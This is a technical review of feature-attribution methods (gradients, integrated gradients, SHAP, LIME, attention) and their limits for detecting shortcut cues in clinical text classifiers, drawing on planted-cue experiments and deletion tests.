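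Scoring the phrases as a group solves the problem, because the group gets the full 0.70. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that group scores can represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated features that single-feature scores can't. However, an auditor who groups these seven phrases by hand must already suspect that they matter and are interchangeable, so grouping by hand is more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding an unknown problem.

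### From one note to a ranking of words

An audit usually lists the most important words across hundreds of notes. To make this list, auditors have to combine the scores of word fragments into word scores, and then combine each word's scores across notes.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "extubated" into three fragments that score 0.03 each. If the list ranks fragments, each one falls below an ordinary word that scores 0.05, even though "extubated" totals 0.09. A fragment such as "ated" also occurs in many unrelated words, so its average score means little. Summing the fragment scores works for integrated gradients and Shapley values, because their totals are meaningful. It is less clearly right for gradient norms, because the norm of a combined gradient generally differs from the sum of the separate norms, and long words score higher simply because they have more fragments.

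Averaging across notes can hide a rare cue. In a hypothetical set of 100 notes, "home tomorrow" appears in two and scores 0.70 each time, while "pain" appears in 90 and scores 0.15 each time. Averaged over all 100 notes, the phrase gets 0.014 and "pain" gets 0.135. Averaged only over the notes that contain each term, the phrase gets 0.70 and "pain" gets 0.15, but this method also gives a high rank to any misspelling that happened to score high once. To measure a word's overall importance, Ribeiro and colleagues add up its absolute scores across the notes and take the square root, which gives 1.2 for the phrase and 3.7 for "pain". They intended this measure partly to help choose which notes a person should read. Their procedure picks a small set of notes that together cover as many important words as possible, so that the reader does not keep seeing the same explanation.

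Positive and negative scores can also cancel when averaged. If "dc" scores +0.20 where it means "discharge" and −0.20 where it means "discontinue", and both uses are equally common, its average score is zero. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 0.20 but hides that the abbreviation has two meanings.

With gradients, it also matters whether f is the probability or the logit. The gradient of a probability p equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is the same for every word in a note, so it doesn't affect the ranking within the note. But it is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so when probability gradients are averaged across notes, a note predicted at 0.5 gets about 25 times the weight of one predicted at 0.99. This is a problem for an audit because the model is likely to be nearly certain about notes that contain a blatant discharge phrase.

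Attribution methods give no scores to text beyond the 512-token limit of a BERT-type model. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reports average lengths of 1,858 and 2,188 tokens for two tasks built from MIMIC discharge summaries. A BERT-type model would process only about a quarter of a document that long, or less once BERT has split the rarer words. Leaving the rest unscored is correct for this model, but it doesn't show what a model with a longer limit would learn from the same notes.

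### What the baseline changes

With an empty note as the comparison, the pain score got 0.15 and a single discharge phrase got 0.70. SHAP often compares with typical notes instead. In a model that only adds up its weighted inputs, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value in this note and its average value in the comparison notes. Suppose 90% of the comparison notes contain the phrase and 10% contain a low pain score. The phrase then gets 0.70 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.07 and the pain score gets 0.15 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.135, so the pain score now ranks above the phrase even though the model is the same.

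Both answers are correct. The phrase accounts for most of the difference between this note and an empty one, but little of the difference between this note and its neighbours, because most of them also contain it. In a note without the phrase, its absence scores −0.63, but a display that highlights words cannot show this because the phrase is not there to highlight. An auditor who compares notes only with one another could therefore miss a habit that is common across a hospital's notes.

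The mathematical arguments for particular methods don't settle such choices. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that integrated gradients has several attractive properties and claimed that it was the only method of its type to have them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies four new sets of properties that do single the method out. But Shapley values also have a uniqueness proof, and the two methods can disagree. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

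### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) asked whether someone who sees only the attribution scores can work out how a model behaves near a particular input. One of their test questions is whether the output changes at all when a given feature changes slightly, which is part of what an auditor wants to know about a suspected shortcut.

Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. For such methods, any rule for answering the question from the scores satisfies

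sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that none exists. Each is taken for the model for which it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives a sum of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and no such rule can guarantee a higher sum.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is a pain score of 6 and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(6) − f(0). Model A gives a probability of 0.5 for all pain scores from 4 to 8, and 0.9 at 0. The attribution is −0.4, although small changes around 6 make no difference. Model B's probability falls steadily from 0.7 at a pain score of 4 to 0.3 at 8, passing 0.5 at 6, and is also 0.5 at 0. The attribution is 0, although the model is highly sensitive to the pain score around 6. The proof generalises this by showing that, for any behaviour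 near the input and any attribution value, some model has both.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary over an interval around its present value, with at least part of the baseline outside that interval. The class of possible models must also include piecewise linear functions that bend where needed, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The result does not hold for models known to be linear, because the scores then reveal the weights.

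The first assumption makes the theorem hard to apply directly to words. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. An embedding can vary continuously, but an auditor wants to know what happens when "tomorrow" is removed and has little interest in a slight change to its embedding.

Even when each word is treated as either present or absent, a Shapley value of zero does not prove that the model ignores the word. Suppose a model predicts 0.30 for an empty note, 0.10 for "dc" alone, 0.50 for "home" alone and 0.70 for both together. Adding "dc" lowers the prediction by 0.20 if it comes first and raises it by 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of these two changes, is zero. Yet deleting "dc" from the full note lowers the prediction from 0.70 to 0.50.

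The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution methods might work better on models trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The experiments included no text, so they do not measure how well the methods work on clinical notes.

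Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing it by running the model on changed inputs. This can take many runs. In their example with ten continuous features, about 20,000 runs detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the inputs do. An auditor who already suspects one phrase needs far fewer, since deleting the phrase and running the model again shows whether the output for that note depends on it.

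### Attention weights

Many language models contain a component that seems to provide scores for free. Attention combines the tokens' internal representations h_1, …, h_n into a weighted average,

h = α_1 h_1 + … + α_n h_n,

where the weights α are positive and add up to 1. It's tempting to read a large weight on "tomorrow" as a sign that the model relied on that word. But each h_i already contains information from the surrounding words, so a large weight on a full stop could be passing on the sentence before it.

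Jain and Wallace tested this interpretation on models that combine attention with a BiLSTM, a network that processes text in both directions. They compared the attention weights with gradients, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For detecting diabetes in discharge summaries, the correlation averaged 0.47 for patients without the diagnosis and 0.38 for those with it. They also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the model gave most attention to "waste", but moving the attention to other words, chiefly "was", left the prediction at 0.01. Notes of patients with diabetes were an exception, because shuffling their attention weights changed the predictions considerably. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those notes practically give the diagnosis away. An obvious discharge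 phrase would be a similar case, so attention may work best for the cues that are easiest to find without it.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on intensive care notes from MIMIC-III and the records of 7,174 hip and knee surgery patients. Attention raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for death within a year. But the correlation between attention weights and gradients was only 0.24 to 0.49, and in most cases very different weights gave the same prediction. When the team replaced the learned weights with fixed ones from a logistic regression on word counts, AUROC changed by −0.05 to +0.02 across the five tasks. This is weaker evidence against attention than it looks, because the replacement weights were themselves a sensible measure of which words matter.

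In reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argued that changing the weights by hand breaks a model whose parts learned to work together, and that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They trained complete new models to make the same predictions with different attention, which worked on the diabetes task with no loss of accuracy. They then gave each set of weights to a simple model that looks at words one at a time. Its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with weights from a model trained to differ, and 0.40 with equal weights, so the original attention had picked out useful words. On a task about types of anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

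Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can offer a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the only faithful one. Attention is therefore weak evidence in an audit, because weights that identify useful words in general don't establish that the model relied on a particular word in a particular note.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) later explained part of the disagreement between methods by deriving exact formulas for gradients and LIME in a small model with one attention layer. In that model, a word's effect depends on its attention weight and on how later steps use its representation. The weight alone omits the second factor, and because it is always positive, it can't show whether a word raises or lowers the prediction.

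Combining attention with gradients can score words better than attention alone. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test in which Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance to see how soon the decision changed. Attention multiplied by its gradient gave a better order than attention alone. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports that scores built from attention and its gradients performed about as well as SHAP, after a single forward and backward run. On clinical time series, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) found a gradient-weighted form of attention about as faithful as integrated gradients and roughly 15 times faster. Gradient-weighted attention could save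 a hospital a lot of computing time when scoring every word in thousands of notes, though the time-series result may not carry over to text.

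## Tests with shortcuts planted in text

When two attribution methods rank the words of a note differently, we can't tell from the scores alone which ranking is right. We need a model whose reliance on particular words we already know. Researchers can create one by planting a shortcut, which means adding an artificial cue to the training data and confirming that the model has learned to use it. They then check whether each method ranks the cue highest.

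### How the test works

Bastings and colleagues developed a careful version of this test for text. They started with three public datasets, each with two labels: extracts from film reviews (about 20 tokens on average), full reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% are toxic. They then invented tokens that do not occur in the data, such as #0 and #1.

In the simplest case, they took a random text, inserted #0 or #1 at a random position, and set the label to 0 or 1 to match, regardless of what the text meant. These synthetic examples made the dataset 20% larger. Two harder cues each use a pair of tokens. In the context cue, #0 or #1 decides the label only if another special token is also present. In the order cue, #0 and #1 both appear, and the first one decides the label. The team also put single tokens from these pairs into some ordinary texts without changing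 the labels, so that the model had to learn the pair rather than react to one odd token.

Next they trained two models of the same design, one on the mixed data and one on the original data, and ran both on a test set in which every text contains the cue. The first model should score close to 100% and the second, clean model 50%, because nothing in the wording except the cue is related to the labels. If both do, the first model must be relying on the cue. Every model passed this check, with a lowest accuracy of 99.7% among the models trained with a planted cue and 50% for all the clean models. On the ordinary test texts, planting a cue lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a standard evaluation would not have exposed it.

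Finally, each method ranks the tokens of every test text, and the team compares the top of the ranking with the cue. Precision at k is

p@k = (1/|D|) Σ |top_k(x) ∩ cue(x)| / k,

where D is the set of test texts, the sum runs over every text x in D, and k is the number of tokens in the cue. If the cue is #0 with its context token, and the two highest-scoring tokens are #0 and "boring", that text scores 1/2.

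### Different models, different winners

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one token at a time. The table gives the range of precision across the three datasets. The integrated gradients figures use the logit, with a mask token (BERT) or an "unknown" token (LSTM) as the baseline. The LIME figures use 3,000 altered copies of each text.

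| Method | BERT, one-token cue | BERT, two-token cues | LSTM, one-token cue | LSTM, two-token cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, the simplest method, the gradient norm, was clearly the best. Its precision was 0.99 or more in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and cue, and its lowest was 0.87, for the context cue in the long reviews. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the numbers in each gradient instead of taking the norm, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. They think this explains why an earlier study, which used the average, found single-token cues only 12–13% of the time.

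The results for integrated gradients on BERT varied widely with the settings. For the single-token cue in the Wikipedia comments, precision with a mask baseline was 0.69 using the logit but 0.28 using the probability. With a zero baseline, the results matched those of gradient times input on all nine combinations. The lowest precision, 0.10, came from using a padding baseline and the probability for the order cue in the short reviews. Picking two tokens at random from a text of that length would do about as well. A paper that reports using integrated gradients without giving these settings therefore leaves out essential information.

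LIME found single tokens reliably when it had enough altered copies of a text. On the Wikipedia comments, its precision on BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000. It did worse on pairs, where its linear formula has to give each token a separate share of an effect that appears only when both are present.

The order of the methods nearly reverses on the LSTM. Gradient times input, the worst method on BERT, found every single-token cue, while the gradient norm scored close to 0.5 on all the pairs. A score of 0.5 usually means that the method found only one token of the pair. In the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have to go 26 tokens down the list on average to find both parts of the context cue, compared with two on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry each token's representation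 past a layer as well as through it.

### What a precision of 0.99 supports

If a BERT classifier relies on one or two tokens that determine the label, the gradient norm will very probably rank them first. Bastings and colleagues sensibly recommend the method for confirming a suspected shortcut. But 0.99 is not the chance of catching "home tomorrow" in a surgical note. The planted tokens are new to the model, have a single meaning and always predict the label correctly, whereas "tomorrow" is an ordinary word, some patients with the phrase in their notes don't go home, and other phrases in the same note may repeat the message.

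The team chose words as cues partly because highlighting can't show much else. They doubt a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar or position from a dozen highlighted tokens.

The test also doesn't measure false alarms. Every text contained a cue, and the researchers knew how many tokens to look for. In a real audit, some token ranks first in every text even when the model is sound, and precision at k doesn't show how often a harmless word would mislead an auditor. Each result also comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

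### Actors' names and site labels

Later tests have used less artificial cues. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, an early generative model, to answer A for negative reviews and B for positive ones.

When the names appeared in just 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, inserting the name of the actor linked to negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. Inserting the other actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong name. Even at a frequency of 0.1%, a name that matched the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points. A phrase that one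 surgeon uses in a few dozen hospital notes might therefore be enough to create a shortcut.

Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether attribution could pick out the planted name by scoring 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the planted name and once with a random name. LIME and a new method based on the model's attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights, both separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. The team had found a few heads in the later layers that respond to the planted name and push the output towards its label. The new method scores each token by what such heads pass on from it, and it needs one forward run, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

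With those heads switched off, the wrong names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30. This is stronger evidence than a high rank, because the researchers changed the model and its behaviour changed as they had predicted. But they compared scores only for the names, so they were confirming a cue they already suspected. They also warn that their method, like raw attention weights, could give a high score to a full stop.

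A hospital's name in a template is another plausible cue. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, planted a similar cue in the text given to a model that identifies handwritten digits from an image and accompanying text. In 2% of the examples, a line beginning "Site:" gave away the answer. Their method looks for small edits to the image and the text that change the prediction, and calculates how much the image and the text each contributed. It then flags an input if this balance is unusual compared with a reference group.

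At the main threshold, the method flagged 73.8% of the cases in which the model had followed the site line, and none of the inputs without a cue. The sample was tiny, with 15 inputs per group at the start and three repeats of the explanation. The 73.8% matches 31 out of 42, which suggests that 14 inputs were each counted three times. The researchers also planted a hospital marker in chest X-rays, and the method flagged every case, but that marker was part of the image and the pool held only ten inputs.

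The text changed by the edits overlapped completely with the planted site line (1.00), compared with 0.62 for Kernel SHAP and 0.24 for gradient times input. However, a method that looks for unusual predictions works best on rare cues, and Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss common shortcuts.

### Deleting words from real clinical notes

Real notes contain no planted cue, so researchers don't know in advance which words the model relies on. They usually run a deletion test instead, in which they mask the tokens with the highest attribution scores, measure how far the prediction or accuracy falls, and compare this with the effect of masking random tokens.

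In *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024) masked high-scoring tokens in MIMIC-III notes. Their model, a clinical version of BERT, predicted death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of the stay, and they scored its tokens with attention-based methods. Masking the top five tokens lowered AUROC from 0.80 to 0.769, and masking the top 15 lowered it to 0.734. Masking 15 random tokens left it at 0.799. The top-scoring tokens clearly mattered to the predictions, but the model still ranked patients fairly well without them, perhaps because clinicians had written the same things elsewhere in the notes.

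The finding in that study that most resembled a shortcut came from inspecting the data. Height and weight were often missing from the structured part of the record, and the software filled the gaps with default values. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed both features, the AUROC of their model for structured data fell from 0.80 to 0.78, although their medical expert saw no reason why either should affect survival. The model may have detected which patients had not been measured, or, as the team suggests, weight may be a sign of fluid balance.

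In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2025), Miok, Klemen and colleagues applied LIME to a model that classified hospital stays as long or short from the discharge summaries of 467 patients with kidney stones. Staff write these summaries at the end of the stay, so the model was not making a forecast. In 20 test cases, removing the one or two tokens LIME ranked highest usually reduced the model's confidence sharply, but after three or four tokens, further removals made little difference. An auditor who treats LIME's top ten words as findings may therefore be including six or seven that barely affect the prediction.

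Many of the top-ranked tokens were underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". Miok and colleagues regard this as a weakness of LIME, and their list looks much more medical after they filter out such tokens, with "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" near the top. This filtering is risky in an audit because it could remove evidence of a shortcut. In MIMIC-IV, underscores replace names and dates that the database's curators removed, and "Your" may well come from standard instructions to the patient. If longer stays produce more of either, the model could be using them as a shortcut. Miok and colleagues did not check whether LIME or the model was at fault.

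Their last experiment shows a problem with LIME's altered copies. The researchers wrote a short, realistic note and used LIME to make 500 versions with words missing. The model still gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, although some were close to gibberish. The paper doesn't give the probability for the intact note, so it is hard to tell how surprising this is. But LIME fits its scores to the model's output on such fragments, and the model wasn't trained on fragments.

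Restricting the words that LIME may remove seems to help. *TT-XAI* (2025), a study of the same kind of task, let LIME alter only keywords and clinical terms. The researchers then removed the top-ranked words step by step and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where a lower value means that confidence falls faster. On 20 cases, the area was 0.668 for the restricted version and 0.742 for ordinary LIME. However, a version of LIME that can't remove a template heading can't reveal that the model depends on one.

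The largest recent comparison on clinical data, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, used diagnosis codes and laboratory results rather than notes. It covers three tasks from MIMIC-IV (predicting death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes), with three models for each. The researchers combined two deletion tests into one measure, which favors an explanation if removing the features it picks out lowers the predicted probability a lot and removing the remaining features lowers it little. Integrated gradients and SHAP beat random scores in all nine combinations of task and model. LIME and DeepLIFT, a relative of integrated gradients that takes less compute, each lost to random scores in three.

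LIME's poor result may be partly due to using only 200 altered copies per patient, since using more helped it a lot in the planted-cue test. More copies would also make it slower, and the researchers estimate that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would already take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP. They did not test the plain gradient norm, so the benchmark provides no evidence for or against its success on BERT.

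Deletion scores depend on the model as well as the explanation. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with simple examples that the best and worst scores an explanation could get differ between models. A hospital can use a deletion test to choose between explanation methods for its own model, but a higher score doesn't show that one model is easier to explain than another.

### Agreement between methods, and with people

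Some studies have no known answer to check against, so they measure whether attribution methods agree with one another. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares the 20 highest-scoring tokens from five methods, using one medical abstract per disease category. It uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number of different tokens across both. The average was 0.335 for the abstract on tumours, meaning two lists typically shared about ten of their 20 tokens, and 0.242, or about eight tokens, for the one on diseases of the nervous system. All five methods picked "metastatic" in the tumour abstract. With one text per category, these figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that the choice of method would change many of the tokens an auditor sees. Agreement on a word is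 also weak evidence that the model uses it, since related methods can make the same mistake.

Other studies compare the words that attribution highlights with those that experts mark. This measures plausibility, or how right an explanation looks to a person. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) examined models that assign billing codes to discharge summaries in which professional coders had marked the evidence. For the best model, the highlighted words included at least one of the coders' tokens in roughly 80% of cases. That model had learned from the coders' marks during training, which makes the result less impressive. In the intensive care study by Ravichandran and colleagues, where the models had no such training, the overlap with a final-year medical student's marks was very low, with F1 scores between 0.075 and 0.166. For example, the student marked "no melena"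 (no black, bloody stools), but the attribution highlighted only "melena".

Plausibility to experts is a poor criterion for choosing an attribution method to find shortcuts. If a model relies on a template heading, a faithful explanation will highlight the heading, and an expert will judge the explanation wrong. A team that picks the method whose highlights best match doctors' judgments could therefore pick the one least likely to reveal the shortcut.

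### From BERT to large language models

Newer clinical systems are often generative models that take in thousands of tokens, while the longest texts in the planted-cue test on BERT had a few hundred. The best available evidence on how attribution works in such models comes from ordinary text. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested eight attribution methods on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

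Huang and Chan first corrected a flaw in an existing measure, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and checks how much the model's output changes. On film reviews, random scores rated as more faithful than integrated gradients only because they kept about 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words.

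After the correction, the best methods averaged 0.51 and 0.47 on the two models, and random scores averaged 0.43 and 0.37. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the words. The researchers can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods misorder the top words. In a second test, which removes high-scoring words, plain gradients clearly beat random scores on one model (0.88 to 0.78) and fell just short of them on the other (0.49 to 0.50). So the near-perfect results of gradients on BERT can't be assumed for other models. But these were natural texts without a planted cue, and the same methods might still find a single decisive token.

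How well attribution works seems to depend heavily on how widely the evidence is spread through a text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) introduces a new attribution method and compares it with existing ones on the same Llama model. On film reviews, where many words contribute to the verdict, every existing method did much worse than the new one. In this respect, a note with seven discharge phrases is closer to a film review than to a text with one planted token.

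Attribution is also harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a probability. Suppose the model writes "the team expects discharge tomorrow" and then answers 0.9. Attribution for the answer may give most of the credit to that sentence and little to the surgeon's phrase in the note. An auditor would then have to run attribution on that sentence too, to find which words in the note led to it.

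Some work on language models and clinical text uses "attribution" and "faithful" in a different sense. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), attribution means tracing each part of a generated summary to its source in the record, and a summary is faithful if the record supports it. A summary could be faithful in this sense even if the model relied on a shortcut to decide what to include.

No one appears to have published a test that plants a cue in clinical notes and checks whether attribution finds it in a large generative model. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model could run one by adding made-up initials to a few hundred training notes from patients who left early, training a second copy of the model on those notes, and checking how high the initials rank when words are sorted by attribution. Repeating the test with a phrase made of common words, and with several versions of that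 phrase in the same note, would come much closer to the cues clinicians write.

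## Searching for a shortcut nobody suspects

Unlike researchers who plant a cue themselves, an auditor who receives a finished model usually doesn't know which word to look for in a ranking. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with images in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their example, an engineer receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, and a hospital is about to use it. The model relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays, and the engineer has to discover this from the model's explanations.

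### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis, and recognising ten dog breeds. In each task they added a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For example, they added the tag only to hand X-rays of children in the stage before puberty.

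They then tested whether a model had learned the cue by adding it to images that lacked it and that the model did not already assign to the linked class. The spurious score is the fraction of these images that the model then switched to that class. If 90 out of 100 such X-rays switch to "before puberty", the score is 0.90. They counted a model as spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. Many real models probably fall between these thresholds.

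For each model, the team produced heat maps, the image counterpart of highlighted words. They used plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals while tracing the output back through the network). They compared pairs of maps with a standard measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

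The first comparison tests whether a method finds a known cue by comparing the spurious model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. The second simulates an auditor who has no image with the cue. It compares the spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the cue, and high similarity is bad because nothing in the maps would raise concern. The third tests for false alarms by comparing the two models' maps of an image that contains the cue. High similarity is again bad, because the auditor would see much the same map whether or not the model used the cue. The table gives the range over the four methods for the hand X-rays.

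| What the comparison measures | Good result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a known cue | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Similarity when the image lacks the cue | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarms | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

An engineer who suspected the tag could therefore confirm it fairly well, and the results for the stripes were similar. For the blur, the maps barely resembled the ideal one, even when the engineer suspected the blur and had the right images. Adebayo and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues (2021), who also controlled what their models depended on, had already found attribution methods ineffective for cues that are not visible. Exactly how badly the maps failed for the blur is less certain, because an appendix to the 2022 paper lists a second set of scores for it, from 0.49 to 0.92, under an undefined label that seems to refer to the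 same comparison.

The results for images without the cue are harder to interpret than the team suggests. For the tag, three of the four methods gave similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on the team's scale, so the two models' maps differed. But the engineer has only one of the models, and a map of an untagged hand gives her no reason to think of tags. Two normal models might also produce rather different maps if their training started from different random weights.

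She could find the tag only by looking at a tagged image and the map for the class that the tag predicts. If the cue is rare, she may never do so. In the film reviews used by Eshuijs and colleagues, an actor's name in 0.3% of the training texts was enough to create a shortcut. An auditor who reads 100 random texts from such a collection has a 74% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰) of never seeing the name.

### Highlights on a cue the model ignores

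The false-alarm results are the most worrying part of the study for anyone who relies on highlights. The team also compared the normal model's maps with the ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity was 0.46 to 0.61 for the hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for the dog pictures, although adding the tag hardly ever changed these models' answers. With plain gradients on the dog pictures, the normal model's maps resembled the tag-only map slightly more than the spurious model's maps did (0.76 against 0.71).

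Guided backpropagation was best at finding a known tag but also the most prone to false alarms. This may be because it tends to highlight conspicuous shapes. Earlier studies that the team cites found that such methods produce much the same map even when the upper layers of the network change.

Suppose 10 of 100 models rely on a tag, and an attribution method highlights the tag in 9 of those 10 but also in 45 of the other 90. Only 9 of the 54 models with a highlighted tag, or one in six, actually rely on it. Testing the method only on models that rely on the tag would not reveal these false alarms.

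Hospitals could run a similar check on text. They could move "home tomorrow" at random between patients' notes, so that the phrase no longer predicts anything, and train a second model on those notes. If the phrase still gets a high attribution score in the second model, a high score in the original model is poor evidence that the original relies on the phrase.

### What people concluded from the explanations

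Adebayo and colleagues also studied how people interpret the maps, which similarity scores don't measure. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the most influential training images, or results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user defines with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

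| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, SmoothGrad users gave the spurious model a 3, whereas people with no explanation gave it a 4. The difference was statistically significant, but the team does not count a 3 as a rejection because it is the middle of the scale. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep a faulty model out of a hospital. Still, SmoothGrad users gave the normal model a 4, so the maps seem to have made them somewhat more doubtful of the faulty model in particular. The word "ineffective" in the paper's title is therefore a little strong for this result. Only the group with both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model, and TCAV can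 test for a tag only if somebody first thinks of tags and collects pictures of them.

A person can also distrust a model without knowing what is wrong with it, so a low rating does not show that they found the shortcut. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews so that these words predicted the verdict in the training data but not in the test data. Nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing each looked at ten misclassified reviews per method and tried to work out which words were responsible for the errors. They could also type in their own texts and see the model's answer.

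With integrated gradients, the students correctly identified the planted words 31.6% of the time. With influential training reviews and no highlights, they were right 3.7% of the time, and most gave up early. They did best, at 47.0%, with a method that combines the two by retrieving influential training reviews and highlighting the words that made them influential. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison. But the students missed the planted words more than half the time even with the combined method, and their task was much easier than a real audit because they knew that there was a fault and that it consisted of particular words.

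In the same paper, Pezeshkpour and colleagues discovered that a model they had trained to detect offensive tweets relied partly on punctuation and common words. They collected the tokens with the highest attribution scores in tweets that the model had misclassified. After removing known terms of abuse, they were left with the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". Masking one of these changed the prediction in 7% to 14% of the tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random token. Some of this may be legitimate, because people who insult somebody often write "you", but relying on a colon is harder to justify. Looking only at the model's mistakes probably helped, and a hospital could do the same with patients whose discharge its model predicted incorrectly.

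### A classifier that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a classifier and reached a milder conclusion than Adebayo and colleagues. They trained 200 models, each from different starting weights, to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. Of these, 100 relied on a cue (a small square, a stripe, or random noise over the whole image) and 100 did not. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart by their explanations, using 70 models of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on that test. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a higher score means that the explanations contain some information about whether a model relied on the cue.

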